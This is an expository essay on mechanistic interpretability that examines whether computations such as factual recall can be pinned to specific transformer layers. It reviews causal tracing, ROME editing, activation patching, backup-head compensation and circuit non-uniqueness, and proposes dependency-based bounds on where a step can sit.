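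To find out which sublayers were responsible, Meng and colleagues tried restoring the output of one MLP at a time. This had almost no effect, which suggested to them that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighbouring MLPs at once. The best window was centred on layer 17 and raised the probability by 6.6 points. Windows of attention outputs at the same token raised it by at most 1.6 points.

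Because the window spans several layers, the results can peak at a layer that contributes no more than its neighbours. Suppose that layers 13 to 22 each contribute a tenth of the effect. The window centred on layer 17 covers all ten, and moving it one layer in either direction loses a tenth, so the results peak at layer 17. If layer 17 produced the whole effect, every window that included it would give the same result, and restoring its MLP alone would be enough. The published result therefore fits a range of layers better than a single one.

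Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve properties of the subject, that their outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the total to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, partly because earlier research had found that swapping transformer layers has little effect. The study that did most to popularise locating facts in particular layers is therefore compatible with the second view, at least among the middle layers.

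### Editing the fact in another layer

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by changing the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. Let k be the vector that W receives at the last token of "The Space Needle", and let v be an output that would make the model answer "Paris". The edited matrix is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

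where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, while C⁻¹ limits the effect on other common keys. Edits generalised best to new wordings when Meng and colleagues made them in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. They took this as confirmation of the traces.

However, both results were averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. ROME and a related method usually edit within layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had traces that peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace at that layer (a correlation of −0.13), whereas they should have worked better if the trace showed where to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to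 zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%.

At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average over 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. That left little variation for the traces to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer from the noisy input that tracing uses. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the trace explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

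Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some of them happen to do so, and that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others have written. They add that this would be surprising, since arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage it. I find it less surprising, because an edit leaves the layers in place and only has to add one strong vector where later layers can read it.

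### Whether a successful edit is evidence of location

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit is evidence of location. They studied truthfulness instead of individual facts, and attention heads instead of layers. Following an earlier method, they used probes to select the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting the outputs of these heads in a fixed direction made the model more truthful, and worked much better than shifting the outputs of 16 random heads.

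The 16 heads therefore seemed special. But the directions came from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probe accuracy may simply have received poor directions. Wang and Veitch dealt with this by training the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At each layer, the edit adds

(a · o) Σ_h W_h b_h

to the stream. Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to head h. Training chooses the vectors a and b_h, with b_h fixed at zero for every head outside the set.

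With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as training without restricting the heads. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the unrestricted result, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

These edits are less local than they sound because the vector a takes input from every head in the layer, so an edit to one head can depend on the other 31. The other 19 single heads also fell short, so the choice of head matters somewhat. Still, an edit's success at one site is poor evidence that the site is special if the same procedure works at many others. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring truthfulness through a few heads requires those heads to be unique, or at least necessary.

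Defenders of localisation can reply that where a model reads a fact is a different question from where someone can overwrite it. Hase and colleagues similarly think that tracing shows where the model's representations carry factual information, and that its failure to predict where edits succeed does not invalidate this. For example, suppose that ten middle MLPs each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and the MLP in layer 6 adds nothing. An edit that makes that MLP add 20 to the score for "Paris" still changes the model's answer to "Paris".

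I think this reply succeeds, but if the two questions are separate, Meng and colleagues cannot use successful edits as independent confirmation of their traces. Separating them also weakens one practical reason for locating a fact, since someone who wants to correct the fact may do just as well by editing a layer that never produced it.

### When later layers compensate

An edit can make an uninvolved layer look responsible, and ablation can hide a responsible layer's role because later layers may compensate for the loss. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence for such compensation. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated important attention heads, backup heads increased their contributions. They called this the Hydra effect.

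Suppose a head in layer 9 adds 2 to the logit for "Paris". A backup head in layer 10 adds 2 if "Paris" is missing from the residual stream, and nothing if it is already there.

| Heads removed | Contribution of layer 9 | Contribution of layer 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layer 9 supplies "Paris" in every normal run, but removing either head alone has no effect, so a researcher who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. In Kim and Lim's notation, compensation is perfect when δ_ij = −g_i(h), which means layer j writes less by exactly the amount layer i has already written.

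Some of the apparent recovery can come from the normaliser alone. Suppose that "Paris" leads "Warsaw" by 8 logits, with 2 from the ablated head and 6 from everything else, and that the head's output is a third as long as the rest of the final stream and at right angles to it. Removing that output shortens the stream by a factor of √(1 + 1/9), or about 1.054. The final normaliser then divides by a smaller length, which raises the remaining lead from 6 to 6.32. The lead therefore falls by 1.68 logits instead of 2, an apparent recovery of about 16%, although no other component has changed its output.

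An experimenter can separate these effects by holding some values fixed. Fixing the final normaliser's divisor removes its contribution, and keeping the later layers' outputs at their normal values removes the rest. Meng and colleagues used a similar technique for a different purpose, restoring the stream at one layer while holding the later MLPs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers then stopped helping, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. This is better evidence that the middle MLPs perform a necessary step than restoring the stream alone provides.

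Models can also be redundant in a normal run, with nothing removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B in which several parallel pathways wrote the answer to the stream at the same time, each using a different part of the preceding text. Assigning that computation to a single location would be wrong. Backup heads are less of a problem for the first view, because each run still has a definite record of what every layer wrote.

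### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test possible explanations exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that link the inputs to the output. They ran every circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the correct answer. They then listed the consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Some of the circuits may differ only trivially, since the complete network counts as a circuit, and adding a harmless connection to a working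 circuit produces another. But many of the interpretations describe different algorithms.

The second way was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. This relies on causal abstraction, the approach of Geiger and colleagues, in which interventions on the algorithm have to match interventions on the network. For example, here are two algorithms for XOR:

Algorithm A: p = a OR b, q = a AND b, output = p AND NOT q

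Algorithm B: p = a AND NOT b, q = b AND NOT a, output = p OR q

Suppose the input is (1, 1), and we replace q with the value it has for the input (1, 0). In algorithm A, p is still 1 and q becomes 0, so the output changes to 1. In algorithm B, p and q are both 0, and the output remains 0. To test whether a group of neurons corresponds to q, an experimenter makes replacements of this kind in those neurons and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's. The proportion of replacements for which the outputs match measures how well the algorithm fits the network.

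Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 ways of assigning variables to neurons that matched every time, including some for each algorithm. Both algorithms can match because q can be assigned to different neurons in each.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so spare capacity may be part of the reason there were so many.

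This is strong evidence that the tests do not single out one explanation, but weaker evidence that they do not single out one layer, because the totals also count explanations that differ only in which neurons they choose within the same layer.

The problem gets worse if the map between algorithm and network can be more complicated. In the extreme case, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm for the task. An unrestricted map can compute any variable of the algorithm from a layer that preserves the input. When an experimenter changes that variable, it can map the new value to any hidden state that makes the rest of the network produce the required output.

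The map then carries out the algorithm itself, much as a decoder with a table of capitals looks up "Paris" itself. It could do this at any layer that preserves the input, so a perfect match at layer 19 would be no reason to prefer layer 19 to layer 2. Simpler maps can distinguish between layers, but the answer then depends partly on which maps the researcher allows.

### Different circuits for the same copying mechanism

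Two circuits can contain different connections and still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the model reads a sequence of five random words followed by a target word. After ten more words, the sequence appears again, and the model has to supply the target.

An automatic search found circuits by testing the connections between components and permanently removing any whose loss hardly changed the output. The search ran three times on each of five sets of words, most of which differed in how common the words were, and produced 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same set of words shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different sets.

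This kind of search is bound to be unstable when a model has redundant connections. If two connections carry the same information, the search can remove either one but must then keep the other. Small differences between inputs may determine which one it keeps.

The circuits nevertheless seemed to perform the same computation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared for only one set of words and added them to the connections common to all five, accuracy on the other sets improved 81% to 97% as much as it did on the original set. In the four larger models, the connections that most sets shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The search also fairly consistently found the known copying mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous token and others find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what followed it. Between 85% and 100% of this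 mechanism was in the part common to all five sets.

To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same procedure found differences in these models in both the connections and what those connections did.

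A looser test can hide the differences between circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in a circuit, even if the search selected only one of those connections. This raised the apparent accuracy of these circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues regard their results as evidence that non-unique circuits also occur in language models. They are right about the lists of connections, but the results also give some support to the first view. Another search would probably find the same heads performing the copying, but probably not a connection that appeared in only one circuit. The evidence comes mainly from copying, with a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, and a less specialised task may not have such a stable set of heads.

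### An intermediate result that the output does not read

Interventions can also rule out a location that looks convincing. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the position of the digit, counting from zero on the right, the answer is

⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15, so the answer is 15. The formula suggests that a model might calculate B^D first, then the quotient, then the answer. The models answered 99.83% of questions correctly on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

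Linear probes seemed to show these stages. At the token for D, a probe after layer 2 explained 96% of the variation in the rounded quotient. This suggests, but does not establish, that the model computes the quotient there and passes it on to the positions where it writes the answer.

Darade and Thorat tested this by patching, at every layer, only what the answer positions read through attention from the token for D. They left the token's own residual stream unchanged. The replacement came from a donor prompt with a different N, B or D. If the answer positions were reading the quotient, changing any of the three should have changed the answer.

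| Value that differs in the donor prompt | Model keeps the original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions were evidently reading which digit was requested, not the quotient, and they read it early. Blocking this attention in the first two layers reduced accuracy to 73.08%, while blocking it in the last six left accuracy at 99.75%.

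The quotient was quite easy to decode even in some untrained networks. The prompts gave N and B before D, so random attention could bring information about all three to the same token. A probe's success at that token is therefore weak evidence that training taught the model to compute the quotient there.

The models may still compute something like the quotient elsewhere. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the answer positions combine what they receive, and they say the final computation may be arithmetic. A search for a small set of attention routes that could support the task found that N, B and D reached the answer positions mostly separately.

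The search found 18 routes across the three networks, and 17 of them appeared in all three, a much larger overlap than among the repeated searches in Pythia. This overlap is good evidence about how information moves between tokens. But each route links two token positions, often over several layers, so the overlap does not identify the layer that combines N, B and D.

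## What a localisation claim has to state and test

Two researchers can name different layers for the same step without contradicting each other, because they may have used different prompts, interventions or readouts. A claim about a layer therefore has to specify these and other details before anyone can test it. The table lists eight such details and gives them for Meng and colleagues' result on factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

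| Part of the claim | In the GPT-2 XL result | What is unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 XL with its released weights | Whether the claim covers other training runs |
| Inputs | 1,000 prompts about known facts | Whether another kind of prompt uses the same layers |
| Variable | The fact that the prompt asks for | Whether the layers supply "Seattle" or only "a city" |
| Intervention and baseline | Restoring MLP outputs after adding noise to the subject's name | Whether another kind of corruption gives the same peak |
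| Readout | The probability of the correct answer | Whether another measure peaks elsewhere |
| Range of layers | Layers 13 to 22 together | Whether layer 17 could do the step alone |
| Comparison layers | Every other window of ten MLPs | Whether the effect is any larger here than elsewhere |
| Class of rewrites | Changes of coordinates, for example | Whether an equivalent network with another layout would refute the claim |

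The kinds of rewrite that a localisation claim has to survive determine what counts as evidence against it. If the claim only has to hold when coordinates change, the researcher can choose a measure that those changes don't affect. If it also has to hold when computation is moved between layers, the researcher needs to know what the neighbouring layers require.

### How the baseline and the readout affect the layer

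Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with two kinds of corruption. One added noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had done. The other replaced the subject with a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower" became "The Colosseum", for example. Restoring a window of five neighbouring MLPs gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but not with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

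Noise may put the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in the smallest GPT-2, on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. They normally give it 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, but they don't dismiss the results with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. Without its baseline, the claim about the middle layers of GPT-2 XL is therefore less secure than it first appeared.

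The replacement prompt also determines which variable the experiment traces. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" as an example. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but misses any component that registers only that the answer is a country, because that is true of both prompts.

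A single patching sweep can suggest different layers depending on how the output is measured. When Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the answer's rank changed abruptly around layer 15, but its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logits had risen only modestly. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how likely the answer already was. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures and trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers most. However, damage to the model can increase this difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's.

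The result of patching several layers at once is also ambiguous. For windows of three, five and ten MLPs, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring the whole window with the sum of the effects of restoring each MLP alone. The peak effect for the whole window was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak sum, respectively. One possible reason is that the layers perform a step together, which would support the third view. Another is that restoring the whole window stops corrupted information from passing through it. Either way, the result applies to the window as a whole, not to the layer at its centre.

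### Comparing a layer with other layers

A large effect at layer 12 is evidence that the computation belongs there only if the effects at other layers are smaller. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends comparing the effect of ablating chosen components with that of ablating random components of matched size. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), each random set contains as many heads from each layer as the chosen set does. This tests whether the chosen heads are special within their layers, but not whether the layers are special, because both sets come from the same layers. A claim about layers also requires a comparison with matched components from other layers.

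One random set may also be too few. In Pythia-1B, removing random heads had a large effect that depended mostly on which heads the draw included. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends at least five draws when the effect of the random set is large or goes in an unexpected direction.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that makes it possible to compare layers. In one of its two tracks, researchers propose a variable, a location in the model, and a map from the activations there to the variable. For example, they might claim that part of a certain vector holds the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The test replaces that part with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

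Mueller and colleagues report the share of such predictions that came true, both at the best layer and averaged over all layers. The following results are for a method that learns the relevant directions in each vector. The multiple-choice questions ask about the colour of an object that the prompt describes.

| Variable | Model | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct option | Gemma 2 2B | 95% | 97% |
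| Letter of the correct option | Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 100% |
| Position of the correct option | Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 93% |
| Position of the correct option | Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 91% |
| Carried one | Gemma 2 2B | 31% | 35% |
| Carried one | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 65% |

A score of 97% at one layer is little evidence that the letter belongs to that layer in particular when the average across layers is 95%. The letter is available at almost every layer, though not necessarily at the same token, because each layer's score comes from whichever token worked best. The results for the option's position leave more room for differences between layers. For the carried one, Gemma's results were no better than chance and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues think the models may not use such a variable, or may represent it in a form their maps cannot capture.

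More flexible maps can raise these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that methods with nonlinear functions substantially improved results in this track. But unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm, so a claim about a variable should specify which maps the researcher allowed. For the same reason, a better score from a more flexible map should count as evidence for a layer only if the same kind of map does worse at other layers.

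### An earliest and a latest layer

None of these comparisons shows whether a step could have been in another layer. The bound below is an original proposal for answering that question, not a published result. It uses the fact that a step must come after the layers that supply its inputs and before the layers that use its result.

Consider first a network whose layers contain only an MLP. All the units in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it, so a step cannot use a result from its own layer. Let ℓ(s) be the layer of step s. Let p stand for any step that supplies an input to s, and r for any step that uses its result. Then ℓ(p) < ℓ(s) < ℓ(r), and since layers are whole numbers,

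(largest ℓ(p)) + 1 ≤ ℓ(s) ≤ (smallest ℓ(r)) − 1.

In a network of L layers, the embedding counts as layer 0 and the unembedding as layer L + 1. If the earliest and latest layers at which the step could occur are the same, its layer is fixed. Otherwise, the difference between them is the number of layers by which the step could move.

In the small network with the gate, the inputs a and b come from the embedding, so the earliest layer for the gate is 1. If a unit in layer 2 uses the gate's result, the latest layer is also 1, so the gate has to be in layer 1. If only the unembedding uses the result, the latest layer is 2, and the gate can be in either layer.

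This calculation keeps every other step in place. If the other steps can move too, a chain of steps may be able to slide through the network. Suppose we add an empty third layer to the network in which a second unit uses the gate's result. The gate and that unit can now be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Their order is fixed, but neither of their layers is. To find the limits in this case, we count the steps in the longest chain that leads to s and in the longest chain that follows it:

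(steps before s) + 1 ≤ ℓ(s) ≤ L − (steps after s).

In a 64-layer network, each step of a five-step chain has 60 possible layers, but each step of a 64-step chain has only one. Project planners use the same calculation to find how long they can delay a task without delaying the whole project.

Staying within these limits is necessary but not sufficient for moving a step to another layer. The new layer must also have spare units, and the step's inputs must still be in the residual stream when that layer runs. If layer 10 erases one of those inputs, the step can run no later than layer 10, even if nothing uses its result until layer 20.

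The bound also holds only for a fixed set of steps and dependencies. It doesn't rule out redesigns like the earlier one, in which the second unit stopped using the gate's result, so both could be in layer 2. The bound is therefore consistent with the claim that a network's outputs don't determine which layer performs a computation.

### Attention and normalisers

A transformer layer can perform two dependent steps if attention performs the first and the MLP the second. We can allow for this by numbering sublayers instead of layers, so that the attention of layer k is sublayer 2k − 1 and its MLP is sublayer 2k. Only odd-numbered sublayers can move information between tokens, and a nonlinear step at a single token usually needs an even-numbered one.

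Suppose that attention in layer 4 (sublayer 7) brings "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", an MLP combines the two into a representation of the landmark, and attention in layer 6 (sublayer 11) carries the result to the end of the prompt. The MLP step must then take place in layer 4 (sublayer 8) or layer 5 (sublayer 10). If attention in layer 5 carried the result instead, only the MLP of layer 4 would be possible. Attention heads at any later token may use the result, so a researcher who examines only the token where the step takes place may set the latest possible layer too late.

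The bound is too strict if we apply it literally. Normalisers rescale the whole stream, so every step would depend on every earlier one and nothing could move. A useful version needs a tolerance. For example, we could count a dependency only if removing it changes the later step's input by more than 1%. The contribution in the earlier example, which changes the stream's length by only 0.5%, would then not count. A localisation claim should state its tolerance, since a looser one gives a wider range of possible layers.

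### Finding the dependencies

The bound is only as reliable as the list of dependencies. Path patching can test them one at a time, because it changes what one component passes to another and leaves the other paths unchanged. However, the result depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which inserts corrupted activations into a normal run, from denoising, which inserts normal activations into a corrupted run.

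Suppose component C needs both A and B. Noising A alone breaks C, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising A restores C, but noising A has no effect while B is intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss real dependencies.

Overlooking a supplier of a step's input makes its earliest possible layer too early, and overlooking a user of its output makes the latest too late, so both mistakes make the range of possible layers look wider than it is. Redundant suppliers need a different rule. If layers 5 and 9 supply the same information, a step that needs only one copy has to come after layer 5 but not after layer 9.

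Automatic searches are unstable when connections are redundant, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This is a good way to find stable structure, but it could discard both of two redundant connections if each appears in fewer than half of the runs. For the bound, it is safer to test discarded connections together as well as separately.

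### "Layer 12 computes X" at three strengths

The sentence "layer 12 computes X" can make a weak, a medium or a strong claim.

| Strength | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | By layer 12, the stream contains X in a form that later layers use | Patching the stream after layer 12 changes the answer in the way X predicts |
| Medium | In this network, the update of layer 12 supplies X | Patching that update alone has the predicted effect, and patching the updates of other layers does not |
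| Strong | Every rewrite in a stated class leaves X in layer 12 | The dependencies of X put both its earliest and its latest layer at 12 |

The weak claim doesn't establish where X came from because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation from a clean run reflects clean versions of every earlier layer. To show that X first appears at layer 12, the researcher also has to show that the patch fails after layer 11 when the readout is the same distance from the patch.

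To test the medium claim, the experimenter has to separate what layer 12 adds from what it receives, which can be done by patching the layer's update while leaving the incoming stream unchanged. The rest of the network may compensate, however. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components restored about 70% of a lost contribution, so a single ablation might show only 30% of what a layer contributes. If several layers produce X together, patching layer 12 alone will have a small effect, and the claim should name the whole range of layers.

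Mazaheri's patches at layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B support the weak claim much better than the medium one. The strong claim is easiest to establish in small networks. In the two-layer Boolean network, for example, the comparisons have to happen in layer 1 and be combined in layer 2, because a chain of two steps needs both layers. This holds only for rewrites that keep the two steps, and the cross-layer transcoder did not keep them.

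### When two networks have the same explanation

A researcher needs to know whether two networks work in the same way before applying a claim about one to the other. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also give a way to estimate whether two models share an explanation without first working out what that explanation is.

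The procedure changes parts of each model that have no causal role in the task, producing variants that should have the same explanation as the original. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for linear changes of coordinates. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer, and 1 if the variant and the other model are each closer equally often.

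Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers implemented six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On prompts like the one about John and Mary, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

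Equivalence in this sense does not determine which layer performs a step. The variants of each algorithm had different architectures, and the procedure treats Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B as equivalent although they have 12 and 32 layers. A shared explanation could still help researchers locate a step. If they had worked out the steps and their dependencies in the smaller model, they could look for the same ones in the larger model and calculate new limits for each step.

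### Whether a step recurs at the same depth

Another way to test how firmly a step belongs to a layer is to retrain the network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models trained from different random seeds. The heads developed at very similar times during training but not always in the same layer. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4. Their position was not arbitrary, since attention to the previous token was weaker in later layers across all the models.

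*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) also found that heads differ between training runs, most of all in the middle layers and in deeper models. We would expect this from the bound if extra layers give each step more room, although the study compared heads in general and did not follow a particular step. A form of weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made the heads considerably more stable, so some of the variation comes from the training method rather than the task. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads, so claims about what the stream contains at some depth may carry over to a new training run better than claims about which component put it there.

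Components can also change during a single training run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. On prompts like the one about John and Mary, the overall algorithm stayed the same even when individual components changed, sometimes late in training. Larger models used more components, so a single head named in a claim about a small model may correspond to several heads in a large one.

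If a step appears in different layers after different training runs, the task and the architecture do not determine its layer. This is useful evidence for the second view because ordinary training produced the alternatives, while most of the rewrites are only theoretical. But the retrained networks do not have exactly the same outputs, and each may still perform the step in a definite layer, as the first view holds.

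When a step recurs in the same layer across training runs, the result is harder to interpret. The step's dependencies may rule out every other layer, or training may tend to put it in one of several layers that would work. With few runs, it may also be a coincidence. If a step were equally likely to be in either of two layers, it would be in the same layer in all five of five runs one time in sixteen.

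If a step recurs at the same relative depth in networks of different sizes, that would suggest that training favours that depth. A chain of three steps can finish by layer 3 in a network of any size, so dependencies alone don't explain why its last step would move from layer 12 of 24 to layer 24 of 48. Csordás and colleagues found a match between models at the same relative depth, but it was in the contents of the stream, not in individual steps. To test recurrence for a single step, researchers would have to identify that step separately in each model, using the same inputs, intervention and readout, and compare its layer with the earliest and latest layers its dependencies allow.
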